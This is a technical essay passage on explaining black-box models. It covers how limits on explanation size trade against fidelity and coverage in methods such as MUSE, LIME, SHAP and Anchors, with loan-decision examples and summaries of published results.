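*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) limits several kinds of size at once. Its method, MUSE, produces rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as people who smoke and don't exercise, and inner rules describe what the model predicts within that group. In the experiments, an explanation could have at most 20 rules, five groups, and seven conditions in any one outer or inner part.

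Those caps still allow as many as 175 conditions, from five outer conditions and 20 inner ones with seven parts each. MUSE therefore combines the hard limits with weighted penalties on the total number of conditions, on rules that overlap, and on features that appear at both levels. It also rewards rules for agreeing with the model and for covering more cases.

On a network that diagnosed depression, MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. Lakkaraju and colleagues also asked 33 people questions about the network's behaviour, showing each person an explanation from one of three methods. People who saw MUSE's rules answered 94.5% of the questions correctly and took an average of 160 seconds per question. A separate group of 11 saw rules whose outer conditions matched the question, and they answered 98.3% correctly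 in an average of 78 seconds. These groups are small, but the second result suggests that well-organised rules can help readers without a tighter size limit.

Finding the best rule set is NP-hard. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a local search that adds, removes and exchanges rules, and they claim that the rule set it finds always scores at least about a fifth of the highest possible score. This guarantee has two problems.

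First, the proof requires each cap to have an exchange property. If two rule sets meet the cap and one is larger, it must be possible to add some rule from the larger set to the smaller one without breaking the cap. The cap of five groups doesn't have this property. Suppose the smaller set has five rules for five different groups, and the larger has six rules that all concern a sixth group. Adding any of those six rules to the smaller set would give it six groups.

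Second, a fifth of the highest score would mean very little, because MUSE turns each penalty into a positive score by subtracting it from a very large constant. An explanation with no rules makes no mistakes and breaks no preferences, so it gets the maximum score on everything except the number of cases covered. With 100 candidate conditions for each level and equal weights, the empty explanation scores over 99.9% of the maximum. The evidence for MUSE's fidelity therefore comes from its experiments. Its caps on size don't depend on the disputed proof.

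### The shortest explanation that meets a floor

With a fidelity floor, the designer decides how reliable the explanation must be, then looks for the shortest one that qualifies. The strictest floor requires a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that determines the model's output whatever the other features are.

The model that refuses a loan to anyone with at least three of five warning signs will refuse an applicant who has four. Any three of those four signs are a sufficient reason for the refusal. Two aren't enough, because the applicant would get the loan if the other three signs were absent.

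Requiring certainty can make explanations long, so researchers have relaxed the definition. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) calls a set of features S δ-relevant if

$$\Pr_y\big[f(y) = f(x) \mid y_S = x_S\big] \ge \delta$$

Here y is a random input that has the same values as x on the features in S. If each of the other warning signs is equally likely to be present or absent, the probabilities for the applicant are:

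| Warning signs in the explanation | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1 |

With a floor of 0.85, two signs are enough, so the bank can shorten the explanation by a third if it accepts a 12.5% chance of a different output. That chance depends heavily on the distribution. If each sign were present in 10% of applicants, independently of the others, fixing two signs would make a refusal only 27% likely. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* that δ-relevant sets link sufficient reasons with Anchors, whose rules must also reach a minimum precision.

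A floor doesn't guarantee a short explanation. If a model refuses exactly the applicants with an odd number of warning signs, and each sign is equally likely to be present or absent, any floor above 0.5 requires the explanation to include every sign.

A short explanation can be very hard to find, even when one exists. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied models written as Boolean circuits, which can be seen as special cases of neural networks. They proved that deciding whether there is a δ-relevant set of at most k features is complete for a class called NP^PP. Roughly, this means solving one hard problem inside another. An algorithm has to search through the possible sets, and checking a single set exactly can mean counting outputs over all the ways to fill in the other features.

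Sampling makes it much easier to check a set if the floor doesn't have to be exact, though searching through the possible sets is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues considered a version in which the algorithm only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall short by at least a margin γ, for example 0.95 from 0.90.

Finding a set close to the smallest is also hard. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest one, for d features and any α above zero. With 10,000 features and α = 0.5, the factor is 100. Listing every feature is always within a factor of d, so an efficient algorithm can't guarantee much better than that trivial explanation. This result covers the worst case as d grows, and the models people train in practice may be easier.

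The difficulty also depends on the type of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason. It's easy for a single weighted sum with a cut-off, because an algorithm can rank the features by how much each one supports the output, and add them in that order until the rest couldn't reverse it. The problem is NP-hard for decision trees, even though a person can follow a tree one question at a time. It is generally harder still for neural networks with several layers.

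A common compromise is to look for a set from which nothing can be removed. For sufficient reasons, an algorithm can start with all the features and drop each one in turn if the rest still guarantee the output. The result can be much longer than necessary. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has missed a payment, and also anyone who has all three of a low income, a short credit history and high debt. If an applicant has all four problems and the algorithm drops the missed payment first, it ends up with the other three, even though the missed payment alone would have been enough.

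When an explanation must keep the probability of the output at or above a floor, dropping one feature at a time can also stop at a set that is larger than necessary. Suppose the floor is 0.70, and the probability of the output is 0.70 with two features fixed, 0.65 with either one fixed, and 0.70 with neither. Removing either feature takes the probability below the floor, so the algorithm keeps both, although an empty explanation would have qualified. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls such a set locally minimal and shows that algorithms can find one in polynomial time for decision trees and some other types of model. Ruling out every smaller subset takes more computation, and the paper's method for doing so repeatedly calls a solver for NP problems.

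### A budget for several explanations

A size limit on each explanation doesn't limit how many explanations a person has to read. To explain a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues show the reader at most B explanations, each with at most K features. In one experiment with people, both K and B were 6, so a reader saw at most 36 weighted words for each model. In another, both were 10, which allowed up to 100.

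Their algorithm, SP-LIME, chooses which predictions to show. It explains many predictions and gives each feature j an importance I_j, the square root of the total size of its weights across all the explanations. It then looks for the set V of B explanations that maximises

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\text{feature } j \text{ appears in } V\big] \, I_j$$

A feature counts only once, so showing it again adds nothing to the score. Suppose income has an importance of 3, debt and age 2 each, and job 1. One explanation uses income and debt, a second uses income and age, and a third uses age and job. With a budget of two explanations, SP-LIME could start with the first, for a score of 5. The second would then add only 2, because income already counts, while the third would add 3. SP-LIME therefore picks the third, although it has the lowest score on its own.

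This selection problem is also NP-hard, but the greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This holds because a given explanation never adds more to the score as the set grows. The score measures the importance of the features shown, but not how well the chosen explanations describe the model's other predictions. SP-LIME treats a feature as covered once it appears in one chosen explanation, even if it raises the output there and lowers it in another.

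### Trimming an explanation afterwards

The simplest way to meet a size limit is to compute a long explanation and then cut it. The LIME package does this for images. By default, it allows up to 100,000 patches during fitting, which is effectively no limit, and a separate function then displays five. That function also hides every patch that counts against the label unless the user changes the setting.

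Trimming an explanation guarantees its size, but the fidelity measured for the full explanation no longer applies. Suppose a bank fits a surrogate to its loan records, with a weight of 0.4 for debt and 0.3 each for income and salary. Income and salary are nearly identical in the records, so the fit splits the weight between them. If the bank keeps only the feature with the largest weight, it keeps debt, even though income without salary could have had a weight of about 0.6 and might well have been the better choice. If the bank keeps debt and income without refitting, it understates the effect of income by half. The bank should therefore refit the surrogate with the remaining features and measure its fidelity again.

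### Training a model to have a short surrogate

All of these procedures take the trained model as given. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity*, instead change the training so that a small decision tree can imitate the resulting network. They call this tree regularisation. The training minimises

$$\text{prediction loss}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{average path length}(f)$$

where the average path length is the number of questions a typical input passes in a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs.

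Training usually makes many small adjustments to a network's weights, guided by how the objective changes. The path length can't guide these adjustments directly, because fitting a tree involves abrupt steps. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small second network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and use that smooth estimate during training. They refit trees from time to time to keep the estimate accurate.

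The method goes beyond post-hoc explanation because it changes the model. It uses a penalty, which doesn't guarantee that the tree will be small or match the network. A bank that needs both could train networks with several values of λ and fit a tree to each. It could then keep the most accurate network whose tree averages at most four questions and matches its decisions on at least 95% of new applications. If none qualifies, the bank would have to accept a longer or less faithful tree, or use a simpler model for lending.

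## Whether short linear surrogates are comprehensible

K-LASSO can always produce a weighted sum with no more than K weights, so a sparse linear surrogate easily meets a limit on the number of terms. Many people also assume that such a short sum is easy to understand. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A reader can understand each term of a weighted sum without looking at the others.
2. A sparse linear surrogate has at most K terms, and K is small.
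3. So a reader can understand the whole surrogate.

There is a good deal to be said for this. The surrogate has the form

$$g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + \dots + w_K z'_K$$

and if feature i goes from absent to present, the total changes by exactly w_i, whatever the other features are. Decision trees don't generally work like this, because the effect of one answer can depend on all the earlier ones.

In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this list with what they know about the disease. A short list can also expose a badly trained model. If patients' ID numbers correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, the ID number would appear among the reasons, and a reader could find that suspicious without knowing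 how LIME works.

But the first premise is true only of the arithmetic. People usually want to learn something about the model or about applicants from a weight, and they often need more than the weight to do that.

### When a weight changes sign

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score, and higher is better:

$$f = 1.0 \times \text{income} - 0.5 \times \text{debt}$$

Both features are on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among the bank's applicants they have a correlation of 0.8, because people with high incomes can borrow more. If the bank fits a surrogate to its records using debt alone, the least-squares weight is

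$$-0.5 + 1.0 \times 0.8 = +0.3$$

The weight for debt has changed sign, though neither number is a mistake. The −0.5 is the change in the score when debt rises by one unit and income stays the same. The +0.3 is how much higher the average score is among people with one more unit of debt, most of whom also earn more. An applicant who borrowed more because of the +0.3 would lower their score.

A size limit alone can cause this problem. Suppose the model instead adds up four uncorrelated sources of income, each with a weight of 1, and still subtracts 0.5 times debt. Debt has a correlation of 0.4 with each source. If the surrogate can use only one feature, the best weight for any single source of income is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the best weight for debt is 4 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1. Debt therefore gives the closest fit, and a one-term explanation would make high debt look like the main reason for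 a high score.

LIME mostly avoids these correlations when it alters features independently, but some of the altered copies are unrealistic, like TREPAN's artificial applicants. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) describes newer methods, such as MAPLE, that fit each local explanation to real data instead. These methods avoid unrealistic applicants but bring the correlations back.

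### A weight on something irrelevant

Even the correct weights can mislead people about the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a very small example. A model has to predict Y from two features, X₂, which is independent of Y, and X₁, which is Y with X₂ subtracted:

$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

The best model adds the features, since X₁ + X₂ = Y. Both weights are 1, so X₂ looks as important as X₁, although X₂ alone carries no information about Y. The model uses X₂ only to remove its influence from X₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

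Haufe and colleagues suggest that age could be a suppressor in medicine. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure but has nothing to do with age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age and may give it a negative weight. A doctor who looks only at this weight could conclude that old age protects against the disease.

According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, SHAP and many other methods can give weight to suppressors, as can simple models that need no separate explanation. A size limit doesn't solve the problem, although they accept that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate.

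Whether this is a fault depends on the question. The weight of 1 on X₂ is accurate if someone wants to know how the formula responds when X₂ changes and X₁ doesn't. It is misleading if they want to know whether X₂ helps to predict Y by itself. For the second question, Haufe and colleagues recommend a method called Pattern, which relates the model to each feature separately and gives X₂ a value of zero. (In the loan example, relating the score to debt alone is exactly what produced the +0.3, so neither kind of number is right for every purpose.)

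### Units and reference values

Weights also depend on the units of their features, so a feature with a small weight can still have a large effect. If the weights are 0.0002 per euro of monthly income and 0.15 per missed payment, another €1,000 a month changes the output by 0.20, more than a missed payment does.

LIME's yes-or-no features avoid this, since each can only change from 0 to 1, but the explanation then depends on what replaces an absent feature. With images, LIME replaces a missing patch with a reference, such as black, a blur or the patch's average colour. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a photograph shows a guitar, and its confidence falls to 85% if one patch turns black but to 50% if the same patch turns grey. Taken alone, the patch contributes 0.05 with the black reference and 0.40 with the grey one. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) point out in *GLIME* that with a black reference,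 important black pixels may not show up in the explanation.

### What LIME's weights measure in a table

For tabular data, LIME by default divides each feature's values into four ranges at the quartiles. It then records whether each altered copy of the applicant's data falls in the same range as the applicant. The weight on income therefore compares copies in the applicant's income range with copies in the other three, and doesn't give the effect of each additional euro.

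Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what these weights should be when the model is itself a weighted sum, which ought to be the easiest case for LIME. If the model's weight on feature j is a_j, then with many altered copies LIME's weight approaches

$$\beta_j = c_j \, a_j$$

The factor c_j depends on the applicant's value, the edges of the range and the kernel width (which sets how quickly copies lose influence with distance), but not on the model. If the model ignores a feature, a_j is zero, so LIME's weight will be close to zero. The explanation also stabilizes as the number of copies grows.

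But c_j differs between features. In one test, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. LIME's weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, so a reader would have thought the first feature mattered almost three times as much as the second. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying much on the size of the weights.

The factor can also be zero. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, although the model depended on it as much as before. This happens when the copies above the applicant's range and those below it cancel out. For example, suppose incomes follow a standard normal distribution and an applicant has an income of 0.43, in the range from 0 to 0.67. At a kernel width of 0.53, the weighted copies have an average income of

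$$\frac{0.43}{1 + 0.53^2} \approx 0.34$$

which is the middle of the range. The average income outside the range is then the same as inside it, so being in the range appears to make no difference.

Readers can misread even the sign of a LIME weight. If a higher income raises the score and the applicant's income is in the lowest quarter, LIME's weight on income is negative, because the weight applies to the feature "income in the lowest quarter".

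Garreau and von Luxburg also found that the surrogate's output for the applicant it explains generally has an error that more sampling doesn't remove. They note that accuracy isn't LIME's main purpose, and that the error can give some indication of how far to trust the explanation.

Their proof assumes normally distributed copies, no penalty on the weights and a distance measure slightly different from the software's default. They expect features to vanish even more easily with a penalty. In a test on house prices with a nonlinear model, LIME's weights still roughly matched their formula.

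### Different features on different runs

Tan and colleagues found that LIME's explanations of images often changed between runs, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described the method as fairly robust to the randomness of its altered copies. Tan's group explained predictions for 100 photographs with ten random seeds each and compared the 20 patches with the largest weights. At the default kernel width of 0.25, even with more than 2,000 copies, the average Jaccard index (the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either) was about 0.4, which corresponds to only about 11 shared patches out of 20.

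They blame the kernel. In their analysis, LIME keeps each patch with a probability of one half, and a copy with m missing patches gets the weight

$$e^{-m/\sigma^2}$$

At σ = 0.25, a copy with one missing patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. For a photograph with 20 patches, a copy with half of them missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and only about 2 copies in 100,000 have fewer than two patches missing. The penalty that pulls the surrogate's coefficients towards zero therefore far outweighs the data in the fit, and the surrogate explains almost none of the variation in the model's output.

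Their repair, GLIME-Binomial, builds the preference for nearby copies into the sampling. It keeps each patch with the probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and then counts all copies equally. With unlimited samples it would reach the same answer as LIME, but Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from only 200 to 400 copies.

Stability at the default width may not mean much, though. By this formula, at σ = 0.25 only about one copy in 440,000 of a 20-patch photograph would have any patch missing. All 400 copies in a batch would then almost always be identical, and the explanation would be stable because there was no variation to fit. The repair makes more sense at σ = 0.5, where about 30% of copies lose at least one patch.

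Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random changes to the image instead of removing patches, so it needs no reference. Ten people rated its explanations and LIME's on a five-point scale. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding, and GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For incorrect predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them see what had gone wrong, and GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. These are opinions from a very small group, and nobody tested whether the participants could predict what the model would do.

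There are many other attempts to improve LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists variants including DSEG-LIME, which divides images up differently, and C-LIME, which aims for consistency in health predictions over time. Someone who sees "LIME" on a chart therefore can't be sure which procedure produced it.

### What a short list can hide

A short linear surrogate can still have complicated terms. An image patch may contain thousands of pixels, and a weight on it doesn't show which property of the patch matters. *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of explanations for networks that read electrocardiograms, gives the example of an explanation that highlights the T-wave, a bump in the trace of each heartbeat. The network might be responding to the wave's height, its shape or the length of the interval that ends with it, and a cardiologist would draw different conclusions from each. Engineered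 features such as the FICO score have the same problem.

A LIME chart also doesn't usually state the neighbourhood in which its weights hold. Nagarajan and Li explain that the more complex a model is, the smaller the neighbourhood in which a linear explanation can approximate it. A chart for a simple model could therefore apply to far more people than an equally short chart for a very irregular one.

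They also distinguish two ways to measure how well local explanations fit. The standard measure takes the explanation made for one applicant and tests it on similar applicants:

$$\text{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g_x(x') - f(x'))^2\big]$$

Here g_x is the explanation made for x, and N_x is a distribution of inputs near x. The alternative takes the explanations made for similar applicants and tests them on this one:

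$$\text{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g_{x'}(x) - f(x))^2\big]$$

The alternative always tests the model on a real input x, so odd behaviour on artificial inputs affects it less. It also matches something people already do, as when an applicant hears why a friend was refused and assumes the same reasons apply to them.

To use a five-weight LIME explanation correctly, a reader would therefore need to know:

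- which output the sum predicts, such as the probability of refusal, and the constant it starts from
- what it means for each of the five features to be present
- what LIME puts in place of a feature when it is absent
- which other features LIME could have chosen, and whether any of them tend to change together with the five
- how LIME made the altered copies, and which variant of the method it was
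- the kernel width, or better, a description of the cases to which the sum applies
- how closely the sum matches the model, both for this input and for its neighbours
- how much the five features and their weights change between runs
- whether a weight describes only the model's behaviour, or also a relationship in the world

The background needed to understand the explanation is longer than the explanation itself. A loan officer can learn most of it once and apply it to hundreds of cases, and a bank could choose sensible settings and reduce the rest to a few plain sentences. But an applicant who gets a single letter would have to learn all of it for one decision, so it adds to what they have to process.

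Some uses require only part of the list. Someone who finds an ID number among the features listed for a diagnosis has good reason to investigate, whatever the kernel width. They can change the ID number and run the model again to see whether the output changes.

### Dense sums and SHAP

A linear text classifier may have a separate weight for each of 20,000 words. It has the form that the three-step argument recommends, and it needs no surrogate because it is already a weighted sum. But like the large linear models that Lipton warned about, it exceeds any size limit meant for people.

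SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values from game theory, also tends to produce long sums. To find a feature's contribution to one prediction, it considers adding the feature to every possible subset of the others and takes a weighted average of the changes in output. The contributions φ_j have to satisfy

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}[f(X)]$$

so they must add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. This rule makes it hard to leave anything out.

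KernelSHAP, a common way to compute the values, is closely related to LIME. Tan and colleagues describe it as the same kind of fit with no penalty on the weights and a different way of weighting the altered copies. A copy that keeps k of d features gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

The formula divides by zero when k is 0 or d, so those two copies in effect have infinite weight. This forces the sum to match the model exactly when all the features are present and when none are. Without a penalty, nothing pushes small contributions to zero.

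Suppose the average probability of refusal is 0.05 and one applicant's is 0.95. Five features contribute 0.10 each and another twenty contribute 0.02 each, which makes up the difference of 0.90. A chart of the top five features would account for

$$\frac{5 \times 0.10}{5 \times 0.10 + 20 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.50}{0.90} \approx 56\%$$

of it. By the entropy measure, importance is as spread out here as it would be over about 18 equally important features.

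The bank could add a sixth bar, "20 other features: 0.40". The bars would then add up, but the last one can hide contributions that cancel out. If ten of the features contributed +0.04 and ten contributed −0.04, it would show zero. The bank could also fit a new sum with only five features, but its weights generally wouldn't be SHAP values.

### What additive contributions can't reveal

SHAP values have a further problem that shortening doesn't affect. Suppose a model uses only income, which has five equally common levels, and these are its probabilities of granting a loan:

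| Income level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both models have an average of 0.4, so for an applicant at level 3 the contribution of income is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 in both. But moving up a level would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Even though this explanation has only one term, the reader can't tell from it what a rise in income would do.

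Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods whose contributions add up as SHAP's do. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's contribution must also depend only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a baseline to the input.

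The theorem assumes that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the type of model can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks usually can. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any value of a feature's contribution, there is a model with both. Suppose someone uses the contribution to decide between two hypotheses about local behaviour, such as whether the output rises or falls with income. In the worst case, their rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1, no better than tossing a coin.

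This claim is about the worst case, and explanations might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether explanations could be used to tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, LIME and other methods that depend only on the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better. On the images, every method performed close to random guessing.

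The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, which doesn't force its weights to add up in this way. The version of LIME tested also differed from the usual software, because it made small random changes to the original features instead of switching them on and off. Its better results on tabular data are therefore encouraging for local linear surrogates, but they don't show that an ordinary LIME chart would do as well.

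*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which linear attributions fail with only one group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed. Grouping may also help readers if they can understand what each group means.

For a narrow question, it may be easier to query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and an auditor wants to know if a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by more than 0.01. By a formula that Bilodeau and colleagues give, n random queries detect this with a probability of

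$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n$$

so five queries are enough for about 92%. The cost rises steeply with the number of features that may change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 queries. But an applicant who asks about one debt doesn't need a weighted sum. The bank can change that figure, run the model and report the result.

### The case for LIME, and a test with people

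Some mathematical work supports LIME's explanations of simple models. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for the weights when there are many altered copies, and concludes that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that LIME's explanations make sense for linear models and detectors of basic shapes. It also finds that, for smooth models, the weight on a patch is similar to the sum of the Integrated Gradients over its pixels. This connects LIME with an established method, but Integrated Gradients did poorly in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, so the connection is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know what a change in the image would do.

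Defenders can also reply that readers use the explanations successfully without understanding the kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues report that non-experts with LIME explanations could pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world and improve a poor classifier by changing its features.

A later experiment with a similar design had much weaker results. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. Participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate in practice, and the correct choice was always the New York model because the test used New York listings. The explanations were bar charts of 1 to 19 features. Some showed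 SHAP values, others showed the weights of linear models, and a control group saw random numbers.

| Explanation | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% |
| Random numbers | 54.8% |
| Sparse linear model (lasso) | 54.2% |
| Linear model with all features (ridge) | 50.9% |

Dinu and colleagues found that people given the sparse linear model did no better than people given random numbers. They also found no evidence that the number of features on the chart affected people's choices. They suspect that some participants picked the model with the smaller error on the example they were shown, a strategy that would have been right five or six times out of ten.

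This is consistent with the finding that people simulate a two-feature formula much better than an eight-feature one, because working out a formula's output is a different task from judging which model will be more accurate. A list of weights of any length may be a poor basis for that judgement.

### Conditions for a comprehensible sum

A short linear surrogate meets a size limit if it has at most K non-zero weights and doesn't group the rest under a heading such as "other features". The limit should also count the definitions of engineered features and the instructions the reader needs for the task, including which cases the sum applies to. Many five-weight charts would fail such a limit because they leave out the instructions.

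Whether a given reader can understand the sum depends on further conditions:

- The reader knows what it means for each feature to be present or absent.
- They can tell whether a new case is one to which the sum applies.
- The features can change separately, or the reader knows which ones change together.
- A repeated run gives the same features and nearly the same weights.
- People like the reader have done the task successfully with sums of this kind.

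Fidelity is a separate requirement.

A bank could meet these conditions with a letter like this: "Your refusal score starts at 0.30. A missed payment in the past year adds 0.25, and moving house in the past year adds 0.10. We refuse applications that score above 0.50. This calculation applies to applicants with monthly incomes between €800 and €1,500." The applicant can add these to get 0.65. If they missed the payment ten months ago, they can also work out that their score should fall to 0.40 or lower in a little over two months, as long as they don't miss another payment and their income stays in that range.

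## What a size limit costs in fidelity

A tighter size limit generally makes a surrogate less faithful to the model. How much fidelity is lost depends on the model, the form of the explanation and the range of inputs the explanation has to cover.

### The fidelity-complexity curve

For any limit K, the best a designer can do is the most faithful surrogate that meets it:

$$F(K) = \max\{\text{fidelity}(g) : \Omega(g) \le K\}$$

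The fidelity-complexity curve plots F(K) against K. It can't fall as K rises, because every surrogate that meets a limit of five also meets a limit of six. Published curves may still fall in places, because the procedure used to find surrogates may miss the best one of a given size, or because a longer surrogate may do worse on new data.

An explanation is on the Pareto frontier if every simpler explanation is less faithful and every more faithful one is more complex. Suppose a sum with five weights matches a bank's model on 90% of applicants, one with four weights on 92%, and one with seven on 95%. The five-weight sum is off the frontier because the four-weight sum is simpler and more faithful, so the bank can discard it. The choice between four weights and seven depends on what the applicants can use.

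### A model with one interaction

In a small enough model, anyone can work out the whole curve by hand. Take

$$f = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + 2x_1x_2$$

where each feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question about an applicant, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The answers are independent, and yes and no are equally likely. The product x₁x₂ is 1 if the first two answers match and −1 if they differ.

Under these assumptions the four terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of the squared weights:

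$$9 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 18$$

Leaving out a term adds its squared weight to the mean squared error (MSE), and changing the weight of a remaining term increases the error further. The best surrogate with K terms therefore keeps the K terms with the largest weights and leaves those weights unchanged. The share of variance it explains is 1 − MSE/18.

| Surrogate | Terms | Mean squared error | Variance explained |
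|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ | 2 | 5 | 72% |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ | 3 | 4 | 78% |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | 3 | 1 | 94% |
| f itself | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The top three rows show the curve for ordinary weighted sums. It stops at 78% because there are no more features to add, so raising the limit to 100 terms would not improve it.

If the surrogate may include the product, a sum of three terms explains 94% of the variance, and the sum that explains 78% is no longer on the frontier. This assumes that the complexity measure counts the product as one term. A measure might reasonably count it as two, because the reader has to look up two answers and compare them. The sum that explains 94% would then have a size of four, and the sum that explains 78% would be back on the frontier.

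Another two-term surrogate, 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂, also explains 72%. Suppose an applicant wants to know how the score would change if x₂ went from no to yes. According to 3x₁ + 2x₂, it would rise by 4 for everyone. According to 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂, it would rise by 4 if x₁ is yes and fall by 4 if x₁ is no. In the model, the score rises by 8 if x₁ is yes and doesn't change if x₁ is no. The two surrogates have the same size and fidelity, and both give every applicant the wrong answer.

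### Explaining fewer inputs at a time

The bank can avoid the interaction by explaining the two groups of applicants separately:

$$x_2 = 1: \quad f = 2 + 5x_1 + x_3$$

$$x_2 = -1: \quad f = -2 + x_1 + x_3$$

Each formula has two terms and is exact for half the applicants, but the other half need a second explanation, and the reader has to check a condition to know which formula applies. Using the wrong one can cause a large error. If x₁ is yes and x₂ is no, for example, the wrong formula gives a score 8 points too high.

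Splitting on x₁ works even better. The formula is −3 + x₃, with a single term, for applicants who answer no, and 3 + 4x₂ + x₃ for those who answer yes.

This makes the explanation much shorter for someone who asks about one applicant. It is barely shorter for an auditor who needs the whole model, because the pair of formulas for x₂ contains four terms, two constants and a condition, while f has four terms.

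Coverage is therefore a third quantity that designers can trade, alongside size and fidelity. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that shrinking the region a surrogate has to cover improves the frontier, so that the same size gives higher fidelity or the same fidelity takes a smaller size. On average this has to be true. If regions with shares p₁, p₂ and so on divide up all the inputs, and E_i(g) is the error of g in region i, then

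$$\sum_i p_i \min_g E_i(g) \;\le\; \min_g \sum_i p_i E_i(g)$$

because using the best global surrogate in every region is always an option. But a single region can be harder to explain than the whole. If a model follows a simple formula for applicants over 25 and an irregular one for everybody else, a short explanation for the younger group may fit worse than a short explanation for all applicants.

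Poyiadzi and colleagues drew 2,000 random points from a sphere around one input, recorded a neural network's outputs and fitted a surrogate to them. They repeated this with spheres of different sizes. On data shaped like two interlocking crescents, a surrogate that was a weighted sum of two features became more accurate as the sphere shrank, until the improvement levelled off. The weight on one feature was positive in the largest sphere and negative in the smaller ones, so explanations of equal length for the same input gave that feature opposite effects.

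On data shaped like circles, decision trees with no size limit became simpler as the sphere shrank. On a diabetes dataset, weighted sums generally became more accurate in smaller spheres.

These are small demonstrations, two of them on toy data. Poyiadzi and colleagues accept that an explanation of a tiny region would probably be of little use. They suggest letting people see how the explanation changes over a range of radii instead of looking for one correct radius. That could work for a data scientist, but an applicant can't tell whether they are within a given distance of somebody else. They could much more easily check a condition such as "monthly income between €800 and €1,500".

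### Short rules that cover less

Anchors give up coverage to keep their precision. Suppose the bank in the worked example approves applicants who score above 3. The rule "if x₁ and x₂ are both yes, approve" is always right, but it applies to only a quarter of applicants.

In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues measured this trade-off for three types of model on data about income, reoffending and loans. They explained each prediction in one set of cases, then applied each explanation to a separate test set. The anchor rules were right on 93% to nearly 100% of the cases they covered, but the average rule covered only 1% to 29% of cases. A simulated user who applied each LIME explanation to every test case was right 66% to 81% of the time.

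They also simulated a more careful user, who relied on LIME only when its predicted probability was above a threshold. They set the threshold so that this user was as precise as the anchors. LIME then had higher coverage in five of the nine combinations of data and model, and anchors in the other four. But setting the threshold required the test answers, which a real user wouldn't have. The main advantage of an anchor is that the reader can tell when it applies.

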